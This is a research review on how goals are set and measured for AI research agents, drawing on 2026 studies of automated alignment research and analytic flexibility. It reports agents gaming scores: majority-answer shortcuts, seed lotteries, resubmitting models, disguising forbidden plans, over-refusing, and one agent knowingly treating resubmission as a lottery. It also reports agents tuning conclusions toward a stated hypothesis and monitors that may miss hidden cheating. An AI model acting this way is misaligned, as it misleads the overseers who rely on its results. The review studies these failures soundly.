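Antoine Lavoisier had to work out for himself what STAHLp's programmers, with two centuries of hindsight, had supplied to their program. Most continental chemists did not think that air could take part in chemical combinations, so he first had to widen chemistry to include it. He could then test an account of a reaction by comparing the total weight before and after, gases included. When some of the figures did not match, he inferred that there were several kinds of air with different densities, built equipment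 to measure them, and found that ordinary air was a mixture. Each result changed what he was trying to explain. He also had to decide which observations to trust, since there was little evidence that metals other than lead gained weight.

Battleday and Gershman conclude that creating problems and solving them form a cycle. Researchers define a problem, work on it, discover that it's the wrong one and define it again. They may do so because a theory contradicts itself or explains more than anyone expected, or because a new observation doesn't fit. This closely resembles the designers' co-evolution, but researchers revise the problem in response to evidence as well as taste.

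Their third case shows that reformulating a problem can also put some researchers' needs ahead of others'. The original protein-folding problem was to explain how a chain of amino acids folds into its working shape. The developers of AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, set aside the folding process and predicted only the final shape. That allowed them to use large databases of related sequences, and the network reduced the average error from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, accurate enough for biologists to use. But it did less well on antibodies and on the effects of new mutations, where a model of the folding process would have helped. The new problem was therefore a poorer substitute for biologists studying mutations than for those who needed the shape of a common protein.

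Historians remember Lavoisier because he changed his field, so famous cases like his are weak evidence of how often ordinary projects need a new formulation. Battleday and Gershman reply that every graduate student struggles to decide what to work on. That is true, but a student who struggles to choose a topic may still go from problem to solution in a single pass. A count of ordinary projects whose question changed midway would be stronger evidence.

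### What AI has done since

In 2024, Battleday and Gershman wrote that AI systems could not formulate even the modest research problems that graduate students do. They called the first version of The AI Scientist arguably the first artificial scientist to address this "hard problem" of formulation, but noted that people had supplied its code, some suggestions and the aim of reducing prediction error.

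The modest part of their claim no longer holds. The later version of The AI Scientist forms its own hypotheses and PaperClaw draws new ones from its results, so agents can repeatedly pose and solve problems by themselves. It is less clear whether they pose problems that experts consider worth solving, and Anthropic still rates Claude much weaker than people at choosing goals.

People had posed the Riemann hypothesis and the smooth Poincaré conjecture long before the 2026 proofs, so they were easy problems by Battleday and Gershman's definition. But Simon observed that proving hard theorems generally takes ingenuity, which usually means bringing in ideas from outside the original statement. Theorem proving is ill structured in this respect, and the 2026 proofs support his prediction that a lack of structure would not stop machines. The hard problem therefore involves both finding a new way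 to represent a question and deciding what would count as success. AI systems can now do the first at the highest level when they can use a proof checker to find out whether they have succeeded, but the proofs provide no evidence about whether they can do the second.

### When the test can come first

A problem can leave open how to solve it, how to judge a solution, or both. People can state beforehand what they want unless the way to judge a solution is open. The Poincaré conjecture and the task of speeding up training code left the method open but had fixed tests for success. Many problems that Simon would call ill structured can therefore still have a fully specified goal.

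Repeating a task can also let people define the test for success before they start. Simon's example applies only to architects who are trying to be creative, because a builder putting up the same house for the fortieth time knows which complaints to expect. Similarly, a team that has released five chat models and read users' complaints about each can say much more about curtness beforehand than a team training its first.

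Reading also settles part of the test, as the newspaper idea suggests. An agent could study published work on sycophancy and propose additions to the specification before it uses any of the training budget.

People can't fully specify a test for success in advance if they can judge a result only after seeing it, as with the conversational manner of a new chat model. Exploratory science has the same difficulty because researchers may not yet have the concepts they need to state the goal. Before Lavoisier, nobody could have asked for equations that balanced the weight of every gas, since chemists didn't yet regard gases as ingredients. In such work, people can at most start with a provisional goal and a date or result that will prompt them to review it.

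### Who can revise the problem

Simon's architect and Goel and Pirolli's designers filled in most of the requirements without consulting the client. The client was in roughly the same position as the sycophancy team, having handed a partly stated goal to someone more skilled. So someone else can revise a problem if they can see that it has changed and know enough about what the person who set it values. For example, an architect who had noticed the thermostat in the client's old house could have chosen the right temperature without asking. Nothing in the studies suggests that a human has to do this, though they tested only people.

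Knowing what people value is not enough if they haven't yet formed the relevant preference, and it doesn't give anyone the authority to lift a constraint that someone else set. Goel divides constraints into logical rules, laws of nature and negotiable constraints. An agent needs no permission to plan around the first two, because nobody's consent would change them, but negotiable constraints are for the people who set them to change. Suppose the sycophancy agent finds a version that caves to the user in only 2 percent of conversations but loses 1.2 points on the knowledge test, when the team allowed a loss of one point. If the team chose one point as a round number, it would probably be delighted to accept. If it had promised that figure to a customer, it would refuse. An agent that knew the reason for the limit could predict the team's answer, but the team would still have to agree to the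 change.

The agent could keep a version that meets the limit and show the team both versions. Designer 3 did something similar with the train toilets. He sketched his container before asking to speak to the railway company, so the company would have had something definite to accept or reject.

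## Does a fixed measure of success carry what its authors meant?

A team that knows what it wants must still turn that goal into a score before an agent can work towards it. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested what happens when capable agents spend days raising a carefully designed score. In the April study, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. In the August study, other agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including sycophancy. The researchers chose both problems partly because they could measure success, which makes them favourable cases for the view that setting the goal is enough.

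### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise models that know more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem by letting a weak model stand in for the human. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

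PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy when it learns with the new method, and C is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers. Suppose W is 60 percent and C is 80 percent. If S is 65 percent, the method recovers 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.25. The PGR is 1 if S is 80 percent and 0 if S is 60 percent. Each point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR here, but it would add 0.25 if W and C were only four points apart, and random error would then dominate the result. This is one reason the researchers picked two models of very different strength.

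In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 by tuning four published methods. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after working in parallel for five days. They shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. In the example above, those two PGRs correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 percent accuracy. The agents had many more working hours and could invent new methods, so the comparison doesn't show that they achieved more per hour. But they succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

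In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people influenced the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. They suggested that one agent use tools for inspecting a model's internals and that another reweight the training data. Nine agents without such suggestions soon converged on a few similar ideas and made slower progress. Their final score was almost three times the human score but still below 0.7.

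In development runs by Wen and colleagues, which were not full experiments, more detailed guidance did harm. Agents required to follow a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full training runs instead of first testing an idea with little compute. Giving agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also led to much worse results, because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. These findings fit the view that people should set goals and agents should choose methods.

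### Where the result carried over

The PGR of 0.97 applies only to two particular models and one kind of task, but the researchers wanted methods that would work more widely. They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks: judging whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, and whether code was correct. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

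In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, one of the agents' methods improved the result by only half a point, which was within random error. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They tried only this method, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, and suspect their own set-up caused the poor result. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the agents' methods fail at scale. Wen and colleagues add that a production team would also care whether a method uses hardware efficiently and fits its existing systems, neither of which affects the PGR.

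### High scores for the wrong reasons

Some agents raised the score without doing what the researchers wanted. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. For the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from several models so that one model's style would not reveal the answers. This precaution created a new shortcut, because an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.

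Other agents exploited luck by training many copies of a model with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random parts of training) and keeping the copy that scored best on the test. In one extreme case, an agent used the luckiest copy to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also found ways to get correct answers without using either the teacher or the student.

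None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. After they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting the agents' submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

PGR is calculated from three accuracies, regardless of how the strong model reached its own. The researchers cared how it did so, which meant that indifference to method, one of the three conditions for a goal to be enough, did not hold. They couldn't fix this just by requiring every method to rely on the teacher's labels, because they also welcomed methods that drew out what the strong model already knew. They accepted a method that combined the predictions of 16 copies with different seeds, but counted picking the luckiest copy as a hack. An expert would see these differences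 at once, but a score would need a separate rule to enforce each one.

Testing on different data didn't always expose the shortcuts. Each task had a second test set, from a different source or of a different difficulty, to check whether methods worked beyond the data used to develop them. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well on the second set, presumably because it contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several kinds of task and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

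### Ten failures and several tests for each

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a broader measure. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods for training a small model. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the method's gain as a share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root.

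A geometric mean makes it hard to compensate for one weak result with several strong ones. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third, the ordinary average is about 60 percent, but the geometric mean is about 20 percent. If the method makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

The table gives the best result for each failure. The last column gives the best idea from a group of human researchers that also passed a check on the model's general abilities.

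| Failure | Gap closed by agents' best method | Gap closed by best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks (giving harmful help after a user disguises the request) | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No ideas submitted |
| Power seeking | 41% | None passed |
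| Hallucination | 40% | No ideas submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No ideas submitted |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

Using several benchmarks made a large difference. In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one test of prompt injection. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test, but 2 percent on another and minus 12 percent on a third, where the model got worse. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark, improved on their own test but on average made almost no progress on the others. A single number can therefore be a poor goal even when agents raise it honestly.

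Sycophancy was the agents' weakest result, and their progress varied widely across the three benchmarks behind the overall score. The best method closed 68 percent of the gap on a benchmark about feedback and 33 percent on one about personal disputes. The geometric mean of all three was 26 percent, so it must have closed only about 8 percent on the third, which tests whether a model changes its answers to fit a user's beliefs. This third benchmark comes closest to what the team in the running example wants. The team's target, cutting the caving rate from 40 to 10 percent, would mean closing 75 percent of the gap to zero. The study used a very small model and short training runs, so the team might do much better, but an overall sycophancy score would be a poor substitute for its own target.

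### Ideas from people and from agents

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' search overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison has serious limits. The people had to describe a complete method without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods per failure and learn from each. The best of 150 scores is also partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would typically be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading laboratories might have had stronger incentives and more resources.

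Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference look larger. For deception, it compares 85 percent for the agents with 20 percent for people, but the first figure averages the agents' best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. The best acceptable human idea closed 51 percent, as the table shows.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. Thirty runs began from a human idea, and in another thirty the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either. It made the search more varied at first, but the agents had converged again after about 20 methods.

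The agents without a human starting point had still read a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The experiment therefore shows that one more human idea adds little when agents can already read the literature. In the April study, however, different starting points helped a great deal. Those starting points were vaguer, the agents used an older model and the task was different, so it isn't clear which difference explains the result.

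### What the checks caught and missed

Each of the ten failures had a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they needed another test that had played no part in any choice. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst of it from 1 to 10. In these tests, the methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

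Petri also gives a rough idea of how far up the agents' ranking a higher score still means better behaviour. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method cut the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner cut it to 2.1. Most of the improvement had come by the middle of the ranking, although the researchers audited only four methods for each failure.

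The check on general abilities was much less sensitive. Anthropic says the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", while *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the same report, says they "largely" preserved them. An appendix by Chen and colleagues supports the more cautious wording, because scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the researchers rejected a method only if its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of plausible true scores, lay entirely below the untrained model's.

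That rule misses large drops. On a test of 200 prompts, a model that succeeds on 70 percent has an interval extending about 6.4 points either way. Two such intervals overlap until the scores are nearly 13 points apart, so a model can lose 12 points and still pass. Any single drop might have been chance, but ten drops out of ten suggest a real loss in performance.

The sycophancy team would have the same problem with its limit of one point on the knowledge test. To detect a one-point drop by this rule, it would need about 32,000 questions. With only a few hundred, it would often reject harmless methods or accept harmful ones by chance. The team specified an exact limit but left open the size of the test, and the limit's effect depends on that size.

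Other checks worked well because the researchers had anticipated the problem. In week-long runs on two larger models, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. The researchers expected that a model could look safer by refusing more requests, so they rejected any method that significantly increased refusals of harmless ones. On one of the models, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points but refused too much, and the best acceptable submission got 22. Excessive refusals contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without this rule, the agents would have returned a more cautious and less useful model. The same could happen to the sycophancy team, whose paragraph sets no limit on refusals.

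A monitoring system that read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers reported none as a winning method. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor could miss attempts that an agent did not reveal in its reasoning.

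The study also left much unmeasured. Some failures may have no benchmark because they are rare or have only just appeared in advanced models, so agents have no score to improve. The capability tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so the methods may have damaged other abilities undetected. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

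These gaps affect the study's most ambitious result. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap across ten failures, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's released version. But the agent was optimizing for the same kind of Petri audit that the researchers used for the comparison, and Anthropic's full training also had to serve purposes that these ten scores don't cover. The result shows that an agent can quickly improve what people already know how to measure, but not that it can replace the rest of the training.

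### Was direction-setting the only human role?

Anthropic claims that setting direction was people's only meaningful role in the April study. This fairly describes who designed the experiments during the search, but it leaves out much of what people did before, between and after the agents' runs.

| What people did in the April study | When | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the problem, the models and PGR | Before the search | The goal |
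| Balanced the labels and removed patterns that agents could exploit | While building the tests | The measure |
| Gave each agent a broad direction | At the start of the search | Where agents looked |
| Dropped fixed workflows and ready-made ideas | After trial runs | How freely agents worked |
| Restricted the main search to the chat task | After agents found shortcuts in the other two | The measure |
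| Patched the environment and disqualified entries | After seeing hacks | Which results counted |
| Chose methods to try on new tasks and at production scale | After the search | The evidence |
| Judged what the mixed results meant | After those trials | The conclusion |

Only the first and third rows describe direction-setting in the ordinary sense. In the fifth, the researchers kept two of their three tasks out of the main search because agents could solve them without using either the teacher or the strong model's own knowledge. If they had fixed all three tasks at the start and accepted whatever scored best, they might have reported an excellent result that measured something other than what they meant to study.

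Bowkis and colleagues expect this pattern in the early stages of automated safety research, with agents doing fairly open-ended work while people judge whether results will generalise, whether a model is gaming a measure and whether the evidence is sufficient. They point out that even tasks that seem clear-cut involve many judgment calls. For instance, an agent that searches for dangerous behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees.

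The August study needed a similar amount of human preparation. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the answers were correct, that the benchmark added something to the others in the set, and that it provoked the intended behaviour rather than confusion. They also chose hidden tests with different content but the same underlying cause of the behaviour. The cause matters because lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, may need different remedies, so a test of the second would not show whether a remedy for the first had worked.

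### Specification or repair?

A defender of goal specification can say that the researchers were still specifying their goal when they patched the measure. They never changed their minds about what they wanted, and they would surely have rejected the trick with the most common answer if somebody had described it on the first day. The patches brought the written measure closer to what they already intended. Schön's architecture teacher, by contrast, realised that a gallery was worth having only after drawing one.

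The timing of the patches supports the rival view. The researchers knew the problem well and had worked hard to prevent shortcuts, but they couldn't list the ones that mattered until agents had found them. Each patch then excluded some worthless results. If a specification is enough only when people would value all passing results about equally, the original measure failed badly, because a useful training method and a worthless shortcut could both score close to 1.

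Both sides are therefore partly right, since the researchers had settled their values before the work began, but not their measure. People who have yet to form a preference face a different problem, which needs a different remedy. A team with a faulty measure needs to find out how agents reached their scores, and someone who understands the project's purpose can often do that without asking the team for new value judgments.

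Fixes made in one project can also become part of the specification for the next. In April, agents submitted predictions for test examples. In August, they submitted trained models and never saw the test examples. They also had to describe each method before they knew its result, and another Claude model checked their code against human-written rules. Anthropic says it began monitoring transcripts because it had recently learned how Claude could cheat. These safeguards appear to have worked, since no detected cheat produced a winning method. But they protect mainly against known problems, and the drop in instruction-following shows that a new measure can have new gaps.

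Agents might eventually make such repairs themselves. Some already recognise when a higher score is meaningless. One agent in the August study described resubmitting its model as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", but did it anyway. It understood the goal well enough, but needed a stronger inclination to pursue it instead of the score. Neither study tested whether an agent that could exploit a flaw in the measure would instead report it and propose a correction.

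For now, the sycophancy team would do well to set aside part of its week for repairing its grading rule. It could stop the agent after a day, find out how the leading methods work and read some of their replies. If it changes the rule, it should regrade the earlier methods. It should also confirm the final choice on fresh conversations, because the old ones will by then have influenced both the team's repairs and the agent's search.

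## Do the method choices left to agents change the answer?

A team can choose a sound measure and still leave the agent to decide which data to include, how to analyse them and which result to report. These choices matter because reasonable analyses of the same data often give different answers. The freedom to analyse one dataset in many defensible ways is called analytic flexibility. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken compare it to a "garden of forking paths", in which researchers can go astray without meaning to because each choice seems sensible at the time.

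Suppose the sycophancy agent tests two versions of the chat model, A and B, in 200 conversations each. In every conversation, the user disputes the model's answer.

| Type of conversation | Number per version | A gives in | B gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm answer, user gives no reason | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Hedged answer, user gives no reason | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Firm answer, user gives a reason | 50 | 30 | 10 |
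| All | 200 | 70 | 70 |

One analyst might exclude the hedged answers, because they state no firm position to abandon. A then gives in 40 percent of the time and B 27 percent, so B looks better. Another might exclude the conversations in which the user gives a reason, because changing an answer for a reason need not be sycophantic. A then gives in 27 percent of the time and B 40 percent, so A looks better. Both differences are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With no exclusions, or with both, the versions tie. An agent that tried all four analyses and reported only one could present either version as better without writing anything false.

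### What human teams found

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The 161 researchers were mostly experienced, and 83 percent had taught data analysis. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues recorded every step of each team's work, expecting to find out which choices drove the results, but the choices explained very little of the variation.

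Political views were another possible explanation. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined 71 teams, whose 158 members had stated their position on immigration policy before the analysis. They reported that teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it raises support for welfare, while teams against it tended to find the opposite. They added in City Journal that fewer than one in ten of the researchers wanted stricter immigration laws and half wanted looser ones.

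That result now looks doubtful. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but found a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. These data points contradicted the ideology hypothesis, and when they were restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Ideology may still have some influence, but the human studies provide much stronger evidence that analysts disagree than that politics explains why.

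### Agents with opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs and watched what happened to their analyses. They used four questions on which human researchers disagree:

- Does immigration affect support for the welfare state?
- Does coffee affect health?
- Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?
- Does the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affect body weight?

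For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 the opposite. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same data and instructions.

The belief was a short paragraph in the system prompt. For immigration, one version described a scientist who wanted much tougher laws and thought immigration undermines support for welfare. The other described a scientist who wanted looser laws and thought immigration may strengthen that support. Neither version told the agent what to find, and both asked for a rigorous analysis. But the pro-immigration prompt included the sentence "You approach empirical analysis from this perspective", and in every round of work the agents had to recall their perspective. These instructions push the agent harder than a passing remark about the user's beliefs would.

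Each agent worked for ten rounds, fitted ten statistical models per round and then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, meaning they disagreed by 2 percentage points about how much support for welfare changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Miao and colleagues found a corresponding gap of 0.028 among 42 human teams, which they sorted by how strongly each team had expected the hypothesis to be true, so the agents' gap was 72 percent as large. That comparison is shaky because of the doubts about ideology in the same data, but the agents' own gap doesn't depend on it.

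The gap appeared even when there was no real effect to find. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any link with attitudes to welfare, agents with opposite beliefs still differed by 0.008. Agents also reached different conclusions on the other three questions, and OpenAI's Codex agent showed a similar gap on immigration.

The researchers had logged every model, so they could see where the gap came from. In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. The results diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents picked their final models. For example, two agents with opposite views on immigration saw almost the same small negative association, and each reacted in a way a statistician could defend. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while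 the other attributed it to differences between countries and proposed to compare each country with itself over time.

The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. An agent could use the stock (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (recent net arrivals). With other choices held equal, using the stock multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, and using the flow multiplied them by 5.3. A pro-immigration agent's odds of using the flow were 2.2 times an anti-immigration agent's. How agents handled countries mattered less. Pooling all countries multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 1.4, while comparing each country with itself multiplied them by 0.75.

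Reviewers could rarely have caught this by reading the final analysis. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses, and Miao and colleagues based their results on only those 137. It passed analyses from both sides at similar rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also checked 40 analyses, with three reviewers per analysis, and a majority accepted 31. These reviewers often disagreed with one another, so the exact share of acceptable analyses is uncertain.

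### Agents that had to plan first

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same immigration question under different rules. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times with each of three prompts, for 120 runs in all. Each agent first had to write a plan without analysing any data, then carry it out and state whether the evidence supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The instructions prohibited tuning the results.

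Agents given a neutral prompt produced results similar to those of human teams. The table compares the agents' results with those of 20 teams drawn at random from the original 73.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates produced | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significantly negative | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Not significant | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significantly positive | 19% | 4% | 16% |

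Claude Code tried about three times as many models as Codex, and more of its estimates were close to zero. Its models were as varied as those of the human teams, while Codex's were more alike. But both agents left out some options that people used. For example, none of their models included Hungary, Poland or Latvia, although more than a fifth of the human models did. Even many runs can therefore miss some reasonable analyses.

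The second prompt began by describing the agent as a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favours tougher laws. This had no detectable effect on the estimates. For both agents, the average moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief.

The belief may have changed how the agents built their models. Claude Code added countries and simplified its models, while Codex kept roughly the same countries and added controls for stable differences between countries and years. Alizadeh and colleagues call this a reorganisation of method, but none of the individual shifts was statistically detectable. With 20 runs per prompt, the standard error of a difference can be as large as 16 percentage points, so chance alone could produce several shifts of more than 30 points among the 193 decisions they coded. That is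 about the size of the largest shifts they report. The two agents' shifts were also unrelated to each other, as one would expect if most were noise.

A third prompt told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, without mentioning a belief. The table shows how many runs concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
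|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select supportive results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed the verdicts no more than chance could explain, but the instruction reversed Claude Code's verdicts. Its estimates changed much less, and the share of them that were significantly negative rose from 19 to 26 percent, which was within random error. Checking only the estimates would therefore have revealed little wrong, even though the conclusions, read alone, made the evidence seem strong.

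Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules, such as a rule that the hypothesis has support if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Claude Code included a rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt, but in only 8 under the instruction. Under the instruction, 18 runs reported support, including at least 10 of the 12 without a rule. But at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also reported support, whereas none of the 11 runs with a rule did under the neutral prompt, so missing rules are only part of the explanation. Claude Code also seems often to have written a rule and then ignored it, since only 2 of the 20 conclusions written under the instruction quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt.

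It isn't clear why Codex behaved differently. Claude Code had more results to choose from, with about 53 estimates per run compared with Codex's 18. But roughly a fifth of each agent's estimates were significantly negative even under the neutral prompt, so both could have found something to cite. More likely, the agents differed in how they resolved a conflict between instructions. The general rules prohibited tuning, while the added sentence asked for something close to it. Claude Code mostly followed the added sentence when it wrote its conclusions, and Codex mostly did not. Alizadeh and colleagues also suggest that the agents may differ in how they handle ambiguous evidence. Both agents have since had successors, which may behave differently.

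The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a belief changes an agent's results. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs, reminded agents of them in every round and looked mainly at the single model each agent selected. Alizadeh and colleagues compared a belief with no belief, required a plan and averaged all the models in a run. In the first study, much of the gap between agents with opposite beliefs arose during repeated revision and final selection. The second study's rules restricted both steps, and its averages would partly hide their effects. Planning first may therefore have reduced the influence of beliefs, but nobody has yet tested the same agents and prompts with and without a plan.

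### Choosing a direction, carrying it out and using feedback

In engineering tasks, method choices can also determine how well an agent does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as training small models and speeding up code, with three runs per task. An automatic verifier scored each result from 0 to 1. The researchers also scored three parts of the work from the agents' records:

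- **Solution framing:** how early the agent reached high scores.
- **Execution:** how reliably its changes ran and gave correct results.
- **Feedback control:** whether it kept its best result and recovered after a change that made things worse.

The models differed little in execution, with scores from 0.88 to 0.97. Framing scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 and feedback control scores from 0.77 to 0.93. Framing scores matched the overall ranking better than feedback control scores did. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, had the highest framing score. LongCat-2.0 had the highest feedback control score but ranked sixth of seven both overall and on framing.

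This is weaker evidence for the importance of choosing a good direction than it seems, because the framing score comes from the same verifier as the final result. Li and colleagues take the best score so far at each of 20 checkpoints, average it over the first five, the next five and the last ten, and then average those three figures. If one agent reaches 0.8 at the first checkpoint and stays there, while another stays at 0.2 for ten checkpoints and then jumps to 0.8, both finish with the same result, but their framing scores are 0.8 and 0.4. Early success raises the framing score whether it came from a well-chosen direction or from skilful work on an ordinary one, and agents with better results will almost automatically score higher.

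The main difficulty also varied with the task. When agents programmed graphics processors, framing was the weakest part, at 0.37. When they developed models, the task closest to the sycophancy project, execution averaged 0.99 but feedback control only 0.74. Almost every change ran, but agents often failed to keep their gains. Across all tasks, weaker models often found a good solution in one run and missed it in another. The best and worst models differed by 0.24 in average score but by only 0.12 in the best of three runs.

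An agent's early judgment can lead it to abandon a better method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and dropped it. When Li and colleagues restarted the agent from the same code without its memory, it tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original. No team would have objected to a second attempt, so the mistake was purely technical. But when attempts are expensive, deciding when to drop an idea involves inductive risk.

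### Which choices are only technical?

Two people who agree on all the facts, including what each method does, may still reasonably choose differently because they want to know different things or worry about different errors. That kind of choice belongs to whoever set the goal. Any other choice is technical, and any competent agent can make it. The table applies this test to the seven kinds of choice that Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary.

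| Choice | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of support for welfare | Depends on the goal | Someone may care about housing more than jobs |
| Measure of immigration | Depends on the goal | Recent arrivals and long-settled residents raise different questions |
| Countries and groups of people | Mostly depends on the goal | It decides to whom the answer applies |
| Survey years | Mixed | People may want a recent answer, but more years give more data |
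| Construction of variables | Mixed | A combined score sets the weight of each part, while taking a logarithm is technical |
| Statistical method | Mostly technical | Some methods fit the data better than others |
| Control variables | Mostly technical | The right set depends on what causes what |

By this count, three of the seven choices depend mainly on what people want to know, two are mainly technical and two are mixed. None depends on whether immigration is good or bad. An agent may properly use the flow because its users care about recent arrivals, but not because the result makes immigration look good. That would replace evidence with a wish, and no statement of the users' values would justify it.

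Nobody has measured how much of the agents' gap came from each kind of choice. In one check, Miao and colleagues told every agent to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined score for welfare support, which removed the first two choices in the table. Agents with opposite beliefs still differed, so the remaining choices, many of them technical, were enough to produce a gap. A team that specifies exactly what it wants to know can therefore still get an answer that leans towards the agent's assigned belief.

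Alizadeh and colleagues' study found differences of both kinds. Under the stated belief, Claude Code mostly changed which countries it included and Codex mostly changed its statistical method, though chance may explain both shifts. Deciding how much evidence counts as support also involves inductive risk, but Claude Code's reversed verdicts don't reflect a considered view about errors. In Li and colleagues' tasks, the verifier had already fixed what counted as better, so nearly all the differences in score were technical. The exceptions were reward hacks, which exploited the test itself. They made up 16 of the 252 best solutions, while only three solutions were new approaches.

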